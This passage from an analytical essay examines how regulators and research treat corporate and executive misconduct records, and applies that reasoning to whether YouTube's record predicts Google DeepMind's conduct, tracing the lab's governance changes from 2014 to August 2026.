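The rules so far attach a record to an organisation, or use a person's record to adjust an organisation's fine. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in its complaint against Drizly, an online marketplace for alcohol, by also naming the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. In 2020 a hacker had obtained personal data on about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that the company had been on notice of security problems for two years, and that Rellas had hired senior executives for several other functions but none to run security.

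The FTC finalised its order in January 2023. If Rellas moves to another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has an information-security programme. The duty applies if he is the majority owner, the chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. Uber, which bought Drizly in 2021, closed the service in 2024, but Rellas's duty at later companies did not depend on Drizly staying in business.

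Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from including Rellas. She argued that chief executives have to choose which of many risks need their personal attention, and that the agency was substituting its judgement for theirs. A forecaster could also object that the company may have lacked a security chief because it was young and had a limited budget, which would make the absence weak evidence of how Rellas would run a richer company.

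In its order, the FTC limited Rellas's duty to positions with enough authority to decide what a company does about security. It also limited the duty to data security, the kind of failure it had alleged, and did not treat that failure as a sign of general carelessness.

### One example under the different rules

Suppose a parent company, Halden, wholly owns a video platform and an AI developer. Each has its own managers, books and compliance staff, and operates largely autonomously. In 2023 the platform pleads guilty in the United States to fixing advertising prices with a rival, and the European Commission finds that the same conduct broke EU law. Chen, who runs the platform, knew about the arrangement and let it continue, but no one prosecutes her. In 2025 she becomes head of the AI developer, and in 2026 the developer fixes chatbot prices with a competitor.

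A US court sentencing the AI developer would leave the platform's guilty plea out of the score, because the two businesses are separately managed. With a base fine of $10 million and a score of 5, the fine range would be $10 million to $20 million, the same as for a developer whose group had never broken the law. Chen has no criminal record, so her past would not affect where the court set the fine within that range.

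Federal prosecutors deciding whether to bring the case, by contrast, would give the platform's plea close to the greatest weight the Manual allows, because it is a recent US criminal resolution for similar conduct under the same manager.

The European Commission would presume that Halden controlled both subsidiaries and could treat the new cartel as a repeat infringement. It could then raise the basic amount of the fine from €10 million to as much as €20 million. Chen's move would make no difference, because Halden owned both businesses throughout.

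The table adds two variations. In one, Chen stays at the platform and someone else runs Halden's AI developer when it fixes prices. In the other, she joins an AI developer outside the group, and that company fixes prices. The table also includes an imaginary order, modelled on the one in Drizly, that requires Chen to set up a compliance programme wherever she is in charge.

| Does the platform's 2023 offence affect the case against the AI developer? | Chen moves to Halden's AI developer | Chen stays at the platform | Chen moves to an unrelated AI developer |
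|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing Guidelines, culpability score | No | No | No |
| Justice Manual | Yes, heavily | Yes, with less weight | Probably not, as it is another company's history |
| EU fines for repeat infringement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order naming Chen | Yes, she must set up the programme | No | Yes, she must set up the programme |

The best answers for a forecast depend on why the platform fixed prices. If the cause was Chen's willingness to tolerate it, the offence is a reason to worry about whichever developer she runs, as under the personal order. If Halden's profit targets pushed both subsidiaries into it, the EU answers are better, and Chen's arrival is no reason to worry about the unrelated developer. If the cause was specific to selling advertisements, the Guidelines are right to leave the offence out. Prosecutors come closest to asking which cause applies, because the Manual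 directs them to consider the root cause as well as the people involved.

### Blame, deterrence and prediction

A lawyer might object that these rules were not designed for forecasting. The Sentencing Commission wants organisational sentences to provide just punishment, deterrence and incentives for companies to police themselves. A rule can serve those aims and still be a poor predictor. For instance, treating a parent company as responsible for every wholly owned subsidiary gives it a reason to supervise them all, even if most have never taken an instruction from it.

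Some exceptions exist for reasons other than prediction. Under note 6, a company that takes over an offender at the request of federal officials does not inherit the offender's history. Under the Manual, prosecutors must give no weight to an acquired firm's misconduct if the buyer found it during checks on the purchase, reported it, cooperated and remedied it. The department is rewarding disclosure with this second exception. Self-reporting may be a sign of a well-run buyer, but it can't remove all the evidential value of the acquired firm's misconduct.

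Changes to the definition of recidivism also support the objection. The definition narrowed in May 2025 and widened again ten months later, though corporate behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in between. Andrews and colleagues describe the narrower definition as one of several changes meant to make self-reporting more attractive to companies and its outcomes predictable.

But the objection goes too far if it treats blame as the only reason for counting the past. The Manual says a history of misconduct may be "probative of a corporate culture that encouraged ...", which would make it evidence of a lasting cause. It discounts old cases and remote affiliates because they are generally "less reflective of the corporation's current compliance culture, program, and risk tolerance". If a sister company has a different compliance department, its conduct is weaker evidence about the corporation,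 though the blame is not obviously less.

This language concerns what a company is like now, but other provisions concern what it may do next. When setting a fine, a court should consider the need to protect the public from further crimes by the organisation, and it may impose probation to make future crime less likely. In *Danone*, the EU's Court of Justice justified the increase for repeat infringements partly by the need to change the conduct of undertakings that had shown a tendency to break the rules.

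Prosecutors' factors are therefore worth borrowing, but a forecaster has less reason to give them the same weights. The Manual's limits of ten and five years are round numbers, and the department offers no data showing that a nine-year-old conviction predicts misconduct better than an eleven-year-old one. A forecaster also has less reason to share its preference for US criminal resolutions, which may partly reflect how easily American prosecutors can verify and rely on them. A foreign regulator's civil finding about the same managers could be better evidence of how they will run an AI developer.

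## What research finds about whether conduct follows firms, units or leaders

Researchers in management and finance have studied how much a business's results depend on its parent company, the business itself or its leader. Their findings can help a forecaster decide how much weight a record deserves. Most of the studies are about profit, which companies report every year in comparable form, and fewer are about misconduct.

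### How variance decomposition works

Suppose two parent companies each own a video service and a software business, and two of the four businesses are very profitable. If both belong to the same parent, the parent seems to matter. If both are video services, the industry does. If one is a video service and the other is the other parent's software business, neither parent nor industry explains the pattern, so the explanation must lie in the businesses themselves. If different businesses do well each year with no pattern, the cause may be chance.

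*Variance decomposition* applies this reasoning to thousands of businesses over several years. Variance measures how spread out a set of results is, as the average squared distance from the mean, and researchers split it into parts with different sources. Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, sets out the usual model:

performance = overall mean + year + industry + parent company + business + error

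Each term after the mean is a departure from it. A parent company's term, for example, is the amount by which its businesses tend to do better or worse than average. The error term covers chance and anything else the model leaves out. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so each can be given as a percentage of it. Some studies add a term for the chief executive.

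If parent companies explain 10% of the variance, two businesses that share only a parent will have a correlation of 0.10 in any one year. Learning that one of them did very badly therefore helps little in predicting how the other did.

### The parent company's share

Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, used data that the US Federal Trade Commission had collected from manufacturers for 1974 to 1977, with profits reported separately for each line of business. Bowman and Helfat (2001), in *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*, tabulate the results. In a sample of 457 firms and 1,774 businesses, parent companies explained none of the variance in return on assets and individual businesses explained 47%. In a second sample of 463 firms and 2,810 businesses, which added businesses with very small market shares, parents explained 1.6% and businesses 44%. Lasting differences between industries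 explained only 4% to 7%.

If conduct followed the same pattern, a division's record would predict that division's conduct well but would be almost useless for predicting the conduct of another division in the same company.

McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, repeated the analysis with 1981 to 1994 data on 7,003 firms and 12,296 businesses, including some outside manufacturing. Industry explained 19% of the variance, the parent company 4%, the individual business 32% and the year 2%. Industry explained much more than in Rumelt's data, but the parent's share was still small.

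Many scholars concluded that parent companies hardly matter. Wang and Coff (2022), in *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters*, describe many replications soon after Rumelt's paper, in which researchers adjusted the method, perhaps hoping for a different result.

Bowman and Helfat argue that the low figures came partly from the choice of firms. A firm with only one business has no separate parent whose influence could be measured, and many studies set the parent's effect to zero in such firms. McGahan and Porter's sample averaged only 1.76 businesses per firm, so it included many single-business firms. A 1996 study by Roquebert, Phillips and Westfall used only firms with several businesses and put the parent's share at 18%. When McGahan and Porter later dropped single-business firms from one of their samples, the parent's share rose from 13.7% to 23.7%. This correction matters here because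 Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX all have several businesses.

Bowman and Helfat also point out that the method captures only a parent's average effect on its businesses. In their example, Disney's cartoon characters help its theme parks a great deal and its films only slightly, and the parks' extra gain is counted as an effect of the business. The same would happen in a study of conduct if a parent company pressed its platform to put growth above everything else and left its AI laboratory alone. Most of the platform's resulting behaviour would be counted as the platform's own, although head office had caused it.

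Vanneste combined 18 samples from 16 studies, with 225,183 yearly observations of businesses. On average, industry explained 8% of the variance in profits, the parent company 14% and the business 36%, more than twice the parent's share. The parent's share ranged from under 1% to 30% across samples. The average is probably a better guide than Rumelt's figure because it covers several countries and periods and depends less on any one sample. With a parent share of 14%, a business whose profits fell 2 standard deviations below average in one year would lower the forecast for a sister business in another industry by only 0.28 standard deviations.

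Vanneste warns that these shares describe where differences occur, not what causes them. If a parent is good at choosing profitable industries to enter, the method counts the effect of that skill as an industry effect. Bowman and Helfat add that a parent with many businesses may delegate more to each, and cite evidence that the parent's share falls once firms have more than two or three businesses.

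### Do leaders take their habits with them?

Attempts to measure the effect of chief executives began before Rumelt's paper. In 1972 Lieberson and O'Connor studied 167 companies over 20 years and attributed 14.5% of the variance in return on sales to differences between chief executives, after allowing for year, industry and company. In later studies that Bowman and Helfat review, the leader's share ranged from 6% to 44%.

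Such a range suggests a problem with the method, and in 2014 Markus Fitza proposed that much of the apparent effect was chance. Most chief executives serve for only a few years, so a run of luck can look like skill. Suppose a company's profits over 50 years are pure chance and ten chief executives serve five years each. Some will have luckier terms than others, and on average these differences will account for about 18% of the variance in profits. The share of variance attributed to chief executives is therefore evidence of their influence only to the extent that it exceeds what luck would produce.

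Vanneste demonstrates a related weakness with simulated data in which industry and business mattered equally and only the shape of the sample varied. With two businesses in each industry, a commonly used method attributed 51% of the differences to industry and 19% to business. With 167 businesses in each industry, it attributed 33% to industry and 38% to business.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied to Fitza in 2017 using a multilevel model, a method designed for leaders nested within companies and companies within industries. They concluded that the chief-executive effect was much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered in the same journal that it was still mostly chance. Both sides analysed profit, which depends heavily on things no chief executive controls, so their dispute leaves open how much leaders affect decisions more directly under their control, such as whether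 to delay a product for testing.

Another way to separate leaders from their companies is to follow them when they move. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked slightly over 500 top managers at about 600 large US firms between 1969 and 1999. Each had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. After accounting for lasting differences between firms, the year and changes in each firm's circumstances, Bertrand and Schoar tested how much more they could explain by knowing who the managers were.

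On average, the managers' identities added more than four percentage points to the share of variance explained. They added about 11 points for the number of acquisitions a firm made, 7 for dividends and only 2 for leverage, the extent to which a firm relies on debt. Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. If a manager's first firm had 1% more leverage than expected, the second tended to have about half a per cent more. This relationship nearly vanished when Bertrand and Schoar reran the test as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier, so the changes came after the manager arrived.

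Of these managers, 117 moved from one chief executive's job to another, and 63% of those went to a different industry. This is mildly encouraging for using a person's record at a platform to predict their behaviour at an AI developer, which is a different kind of business.

Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, used the same approach and found that managers help explain how exposed firms are to market-wide risks. But *Revisiting managerial "style"* found mostly weaker results when it tried to replicate a leading paper of this kind. It then assigned managers to firms at random, which should have removed any real effect of style, and the results were generally about as strong as with the true assignments. The explanatory power of managers' identities may therefore be largely a statistical artefact. This objection is weaker against the evidence that habits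 persist from one firm to the next, since random assignment gives a manager's two firms no reason to resemble each other.

### When the board did not choose the moment

Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that companies don't hire top managers at random, so their results don't show what managers cause. A board that has already decided to cut costs may hire a chief executive known for cutting them. The executive's record then predicts what the company will do, even though the board made the decision.

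Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tried to remove the effect of the board's choice by studying leadership changes the board had not planned. In *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), an early version of their work, they examined 8,615 US firms between 1990 and 2007 and identified chief executives who had left because of death, ill health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement. They found no significant evidence of unusual changes afterwards in asset growth, investment, leverage or profitability.

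The published version of *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compares leadership departures that were independent of the firm's situation with those that were not, such as dismissals. Unusually large policy changes followed only the second type. These changes were larger where the firm could probably choose from more candidates, which suggests that boards were selecting leaders for the policies they would bring. The researchers accept that such leaders may cause the changes, but think that boards anticipate them.

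Evidence from unplanned departures is scarce. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) searched press releases, news reports and company filings for chief executives of listed US firms who died between 1980 and 2012, and found 449, of whom only 152 died suddenly. In Denmark, firms' profitability, investment and sales growth have tended to decline after a chief executive's death. This contradicts Fee and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A firm can do worse without a capable leader even if the successor keeps the same policies, and policies matter more than profits for forecasting conduct.

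Fee and colleagues' results mean that how a leader got the job matters to a forecaster. If a board hires the former head of a platform to run an AI laboratory, the board's reasons may predict the laboratory's conduct better than the new head's history does. That history matters more if the board hired the person to repeat what they had done before. If it hired them for their engineering knowledge and told them to be more careful with users, their record with users could mislead. A controlling owner's preferences might have more effect than an ordinary chief executive's, because no independent board chose the owner and none can easily stop them, but Fee and colleagues' results don't establish how much more.

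### Repeat offending among financial advisers

Misconduct is closer than profit to what critics of platforms worry about, and the best data on it concern financial advisers. US advisers have public disciplinary records that follow them from employer to employer. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records to study individuals and firms together in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*.

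Egan and colleagues' data covered about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. According to the working-paper version, they counted as misconduct only six of the regulator's 23 categories of disclosure, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and customer disputes that the customer won or settled. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Among currently registered advisers with such a record, 27% had offended more than once. If misconduct occurred at random, the figure would have been about 2%.

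Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit an offence. The difference held among advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, so the firms they worked for cannot fully explain it. Part of the pattern may be an artefact, because one offence can lead to several disclosures in different years. But the chance of a new disclosure stayed high for years. It was 11% one year after an earlier disclosure, about 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine, compared with 0.6% in an average year for all advisers.

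These figures support taking a person's record seriously and giving older conduct less weight. But even a strong statistical relationship may not allow a confident prediction about an individual. An adviser with any earlier offence had roughly a 3% chance of offending in a given year, so about 97 out of 100 such advisers would have no new disclosure that year.

Misconduct rates also differed between firms. More than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct at Oppenheimer & Co., Wells Fargo Advisors Financial Network and First Allied Securities, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The differences persisted over time and remained after Egan and colleagues allowed for the firms' business models. Advisers were more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives and officers had records of misconduct.

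Egan and colleagues also had to choose a unit of analysis. Wells Fargo runs several advisory businesses under separate registration numbers, including one made up of independent advisers and another of its own staff. The researchers treated each business as a firm because they wanted to know how misconduct varied between lines of business and thought any merging would be arbitrary. Some of their "firms" are therefore divisions of a larger company, so some of the differences between firms in their data are evidence that the unit below the parent company matters.

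A firm may have a bad record because it makes its staff behave worse or because it hires people who already behaved badly. Egan and colleagues found clear signs of selective hiring. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found work in the industry within a year, typically at firms that employed more past offenders. Firms that hired more offenders were also less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct.

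### Can misconduct spread through a firm?

Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham tested whether colleagues influence each other's conduct in *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), which also uses the records of US financial advisers. People choose where to work, so finding offenders together is weak evidence that they influenced each other. The researchers therefore studied mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. They compared branches of the same merged firm, which had the same owner and went through the same merger but gained different colleagues.

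Advisers became about 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the merger brought them colleagues with a history of it, and the effect was stronger between people of similar backgrounds. Egan and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as consistent with their finding that misconduct varies systematically between firms.

Because the comparison is between branches of one firm, it is good evidence that conduct can spread through personal contact, separately from head office's actions. It suggests that an observer should ask who works with whom. An AI team that shares an office and managers with a platform's staff is more exposed to their habits than a team in another country that shares only an owner with them. However, this research concerns people doing the same job, and an engineer who trains models may have little opportunity to copy a content moderator.

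Leaders can also influence a company's conduct. Lee Biggerstaff, David Cicero and Andy Puckett, in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior* (2015), studied chief executives who had benefited from backdating share options. Backdating means pretending that a company granted options on an earlier day, when its shares were cheaper, which makes the options more valuable. Because the executive benefits personally, the researchers could examine whether backdating was associated with other misbehaviour by the company.

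Companies led by these executives were more likely to overstate their profits and made less profitable acquisitions. The pattern was concentrated among chief executives hired from outside, and the misbehaviour increased after they arrived, which makes it less likely that the companies had simply corrupted their leaders. Fee and colleagues' objection still partly applies, because a board that hires such a person may be careless in other ways. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the argument that critics make about a controlling person, because it links one person's dishonesty to a different kind of misconduct by the company they run.

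Evidence on repeat offending by whole companies is older and harder to interpret. In *Corporate Crime* (1980), Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager counted the violations that US federal agencies charged large companies with in 1975 and 1976. Thirty-eight manufacturers, about 8% of those studied, accounted for 52% of the manufacturers' violations. Some of this concentration probably arose because some companies had more opportunities to offend than others, and company-wide totals don't show which divisions were responsible.

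### An illustrative forecast

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much a platform's record could change a forecast about an AI division. Suppose researchers scored conduct on a common scale and found that the company explained 10% of the variance, the division 30%, the leader 20% and chance 40%. Suppose also that these influences are independent and the scores are normally distributed.

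An observer sees a platform once, and its conduct is 2 standard deviations worse than average. To forecast the AI unit's conduct, the observer multiplies 2 by the fraction of variance that comes from sources common to both units. If they share only a company, the forecast is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 standard deviations worse than average. If they share only a leader, as when one person runs a platform at one company and an AI developer at another, it is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. If they share both, it is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

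A longer record helps because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If the observer averages *n* separate observations of the platform, the multiplier becomes

shared share / (0.6 + 0.4/*n*)

In the denominator, 0.6 is the combined share of company, division and leader, which stays the same however long the record is, and 0.4 is the share due to chance, which shrinks as observations are added. With one observation the denominator is 1, which gives the figures above. With more observations it falls toward 0.6, so the multiplier can never exceed 0.17 for the company alone, 0.33 for the leader alone or 0.5 for both.

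The table gives forecasts for a platform whose average conduct is 2 standard deviations worse than the mean, in standard deviations worse than average.

| What the platform and the AI division have in common | Forecast from one observation | Chance that the AI division is among the worst 10%, from one observation | Forecast from ten observations | Forecast from an endless record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
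| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Company only | 0.2 | 14% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Leader only | 0.4 | 18% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Company and leader | 0.6 | 24% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the platform and the AI division share both a company and a leader, one very bad observation of the platform raises the chance that the AI division is among the worst tenth from 10% to 24%. There is still a 76% chance that it is not, but the increase could easily justify an inspection or a closer reading of the developer's safety reports.

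Ten observations of the platform improve the forecast nearly as much as an unlimited record would. The forecast has a ceiling because the platform's own peculiarities never average out, and an observer who has watched only the platform can't tell how much of its conduct comes from the company and how much from the platform itself. Records from other divisions would help more than a longer record of the platform. With unlimited records of three divisions under the same company and leader, the ceiling on the multiplier would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

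The calculation treats each influence as either wholly shared or not shared at all, but real links are often partial. A leader might set every policy at the platform but intervene only occasionally at the AI developer. If the leader's influence on one had a correlation of 0.5 with their influence on the other, the leader's contribution would drop from 0.2 to 0.1 and the forecast from 0.4 to 0.2. The calculation can also understate how much is shared. If the platform's managers and working methods moved to the AI division, part of the division's 30% would be shared, and the forecast should be worse than the table suggests.

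### Applying the figures to technology companies

Vanneste's 14% and 36% describe profit, so substituting them for the invented shares would not produce a sound forecast of AI safety. A parent company may control conduct more or less tightly than it controls profit. For example, a parent that lets every division set its own prices might send all legal and safety questions to a single office. The parent would then account for little of the variation in profits but much of the variation in safety reviews.

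The research on leaders offers little evidence about founders. Bertrand and Schoar explain that they could separate a manager's effect from a firm's only if the manager had worked at more than one firm, so founders who stay at their companies for life contribute nothing to the estimates. Founders with voting control are also rare among large listed firms, and people who run several companies at once are rarer still. The averages come mostly from professional managers whom a board hired and could dismiss, so they apply better to Pichai and Nadella than to Musk.

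Google, Microsoft and Musk's companies are also too few to estimate the shares of variation in conduct from. Even if someone measured each group's average conduct perfectly and used the three averages to estimate how much such groups vary in general, the 95% confidence interval for that variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it, under the usual statistical assumptions. A forecaster therefore has to assume the shares, and should check whether the conclusion holds when the company's share is 2% and when it is 25%.

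## Google: what YouTube's record says about Google DeepMind

Google has owned YouTube since 2006 and bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. It has gradually taken closer control of the laboratory, so YouTube's record is more useful for predicting DeepMind's conduct today than it was in 2016, even though Google already owned both then. A forecaster who treated DeepMind as a separate unit in 2016 may have been right, but would often be wrong to do so now.

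### The case for treating DeepMind separately

DeepMind's founders negotiated limits on Google's power before they sold the company. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the contract, an ethics board would also have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

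The contract could restrain Google only if the board did its job. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, and according to Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind researcher who objected to the 2026 Pentagon contract, it held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively lapsed. This weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence of autonomy, since parent companies rarely sign away control of a subsidiary's most valuable future product.

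How Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory is better evidence. Cai recalls in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report from August 2026, that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. If Cai's account is right, DeepMind's head was willing to refuse the parent company. DeepMind also encouraged staff to pursue side projects, and until 2026 some teams kept unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Google's Gemini models.

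Distance also weakens the case for linking YouTube's record to DeepMind. Misconduct among financial advisers spread between people who worked together, but DeepMind's researchers were in London and YouTube's managers were in California. Google had AI researchers outside DeepMind who worked on its consumer products. The best known group was Google Brain, whose software YouTube's recommendation system was using by 2016. At that time, YouTube was more closely connected to Brain than to DeepMind.

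DeepMind's managers spent years trying to turn their informal freedom into legal separation. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the attempt ended. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

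The bid for independence suggests that DeepMind's managers had aims of their own and pursued them against the parent company's wishes, which is a good reason to treat a division as a unit of analysis. But they would hardly have sought independence for so long if they had already had it. Alphabet's refusal showed that it could overrule them on the laboratory's legal form, but it doesn't show how often Alphabet overruled them on research.

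Hassabis then put the energy of the negotiation into "creating real trust" instead, in words that Kirsch quotes. That may have protected the laboratory well for a time. But an understanding between executives is less durable than a legal structure, because it may not last after one of them leaves the job.

### The 2023 merger and the transfers that followed

In April 2023, as it hurried to respond to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. In a message to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), he called for greater speed and simpler decision-making, and promised products "across Google and Alphabet". The announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, listed YouTube among the products Google had been improving with AI since it became an "AI-first company" in 2016.

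Google DeepMind inherited the histories of both DeepMind and Google Brain, so the earlier problem of merged companies applies here. DeepMind's chief executive took charge, which suggests continuity with the London laboratory. But many of the combined staff came from Brain and had spent years inside Google, some working on its products. In the same year, Alphabet stopped reporting DeepMind under "Other Bets", which is separate from Google's main businesses, and moved the laboratory's costs to the corporate centre because it was working more closely with the rest of the group.

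Google kept moving teams into Google DeepMind. In the 2024 announcement *Building for our AI future*, Pichai described consolidating the teams that build AI models. Responsible-AI staff from Google's research division moved to Google DeepMind that year, followed by the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Google's *The AI opportunity* explains that bringing the app and model teams together would improve feedback between them and get new models into the app faster.

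The transfers gave Hassabis more staff and control of a major consumer app, although people often describe these changes as Google absorbing DeepMind. A laboratory can become more closely tied to its parent company and gain power within it at the same time. The app matters most to a forecaster because of how it changed Google DeepMind's work. Before the transfer, the laboratory mainly did research and supplied models to other parts of Google. Afterwards it also ran a service that, like YouTube, needed the public to keep coming back.

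YouTube and Google DeepMind also exchange resources. YouTube confirmed in 2025 that Google trains Gemini and the video generator Veo on some of the site's videos. YouTube offers Veo to people who make short videos for the site. Veo's use on YouTube is more informative than the training data because staff from both sides have to decide what users may generate and how to label it. Those decisions would show how the two businesses behave when they work together.

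### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who became its chair. According to the memos Google published, Hassabis would advise on models and research from London, continue to lead Alphabet's drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and work with Pichai on AGI strategy.

Much of this had happened already. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Kavukcuoglu would become Google's chief AI architect and report directly to Pichai. He moved from London to Google's headquarters in California for the job. Five people told Cai that he had overseen model development for more than a year before the reorganisation, and two said that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project began in 2023. One of the engineers who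 spoke to Nolan also described Google slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Anyone comparing the laboratory's conduct under the two leaders should therefore not use August 2026 as the dividing line.

Other changes were new. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced that several non-technical teams would leave DeepMind and report to corporate Google, two of Cai's sources said. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, both among Gemini's original technical leads, left to start a company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He presented this as an advantage of leaving a public company. That suggests Google's finances had limited what its researchers could do, although founders naturally stress how their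 new ventures differ.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this, and its leaders told staff that day-to-day work would stay the same, but the company declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes. The transfer of teams is better evidence for the engineers' view than their general impressions are, because it is a specific change that left fewer functions under the laboratory's control. Google may still be right that research remains autonomous, since a laboratory can lose its separate administrative staff and still choose its own experiments.

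A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. That would be evidence that DeepMind is a separate unit if he had used this power to refuse something Pichai wanted, but no such refusal is publicly known. He had a reputation within Google for paying more attention than others to commercial uses of AI, and managers in Google's cloud business expected his appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce AI chips.

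### Who decided on the Pentagon contract

The contract that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks offers a test of who decides how Gemini is used. In 2018, after protests over an earlier military project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and the contract followed in April 2026.

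Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the deal, had tried to stop it. Turner says more than 250 of the laboratory's staff signed a petition asking Dean to oppose it. Turner also wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff, but Google signed the deal. In May a group of DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as an attempt to regain some of their influence.

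None of this shows that Google overruled Hassabis. He maintained that DeepMind's principles had not changed, and he may have agreed with the deal. Agreement and obedience are hard to distinguish from outside the company. Either way, Google is the right unit of analysis for who may use Gemini, because Google made and withdrew the promise, and the laboratory's staff could not hold the company to the original terms. A forecast about Google's next military contract should therefore start from the company's earlier ones, including those that its cloud business signed.

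The same reasoning doesn't apply to every decision about Gemini. Staff at the laboratory may still choose how to test a model for dangerous abilities, even though headquarters decides which governments can buy it.

### Do the founders' votes make it personal?

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, have long held most of Alphabet's votes between them because their shares carry ten votes each. Together they could replace Pichai. Google's position still differs from that of Musk's companies, because neither founder has a majority alone and neither holds an executive post.

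Brin has nevertheless become closely involved in AI. Cai reports that in April 2026 he urged hundreds of the laboratory's employees to move faster. He has also used his influence as a founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, which summarises another outlet's report based on a dozen people familiar with the company, Kavukcuoglu leads Gemini from a desk beside Brin's. One of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's support.

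Brin's preferences therefore help predict how Google will divide its computing power, and perhaps how much haste it will tolerate, but they do little to connect Gemini with YouTube. YouTube's record would count as Brin's only if he had shaped the decisions that caused its problems, and the accounts of his return concern Gemini. A forecaster worried about Brin's effect on Google DeepMind would learn more from what he has done there since ChatGPT appeared than from YouTube's record.

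Pichai is a more plausible personal link. He has headed Google since 2015, so his tenure covers more than a decade of YouTube's record, and Kavukcuoglu reports to him. But his position alone doesn't establish which of YouTube's features he chose. YouTube has had its own chief executive throughout, so the internal record would have to distinguish Pichai's decisions from those of YouTube's chief executive.

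### How the links have changed

The table applies the five links to YouTube and the laboratory at three dates.

| Link | 2016 | 2023, after the merger | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | DeepMind has its own leaders and researchers in London | Brain's staff join, some with long experience of Google's products | Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters; YouTube still has its own managers |
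| Decision rights | Hassabis runs the laboratory, and a contract limits Google's control of its technology | Hassabis still runs it, but Alphabet has refused legal separation | Kavukcuoglu has the final say in the laboratory and reports to Pichai; Google sets the terms of military use |
| Incentives | DeepMind mostly pursues research; YouTube sells advertising | The laboratory is under pressure to catch up with ChatGPT | The laboratory also runs a consumer app and is under pressure to make money from Gemini; YouTube still sells advertising |
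| Internal controls | DeepMind has an ethics board, but it seems to be inactive | Under the 2021 plan, a board made up mostly of Google executives reviews the laboratory's work | Responsible-AI staff work inside the laboratory, while some non-technical teams report to corporate Google |
| Resources | Google provides money and computing power | Google provides these and Brain's staff | The laboratory shares chips with other Google businesses, trains models on YouTube videos and supplies Veo to YouTube |
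| Best unit for most forecasts | The division | The division for research, the company for products | The company for sales and strategy, the division for research, the app team for the chatbot's design |

In 2016 the clearest link between YouTube and DeepMind was money, which is weak evidence on its own. A court would also have found it easier then than now to decide whether DeepMind was a separately managed line of business. Decision rights and resources have changed most since. People and internal controls have changed less clearly, because DeepMind's closer ties to headquarters don't necessarily mean closer ties to YouTube. Two divisions may both report to Pichai but have different reviewers and staff and rarely work together.

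Incentives are the hardest link to judge. Google delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months in the summer of 2026, and Cai's sources explained that the model still trailed its rivals in internal tests of abilities such as coding. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Google doesn't rush products out. The company may have been protecting its position, and it might not delay a competitive model to make it safer.

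### The YouTube verdict as a test

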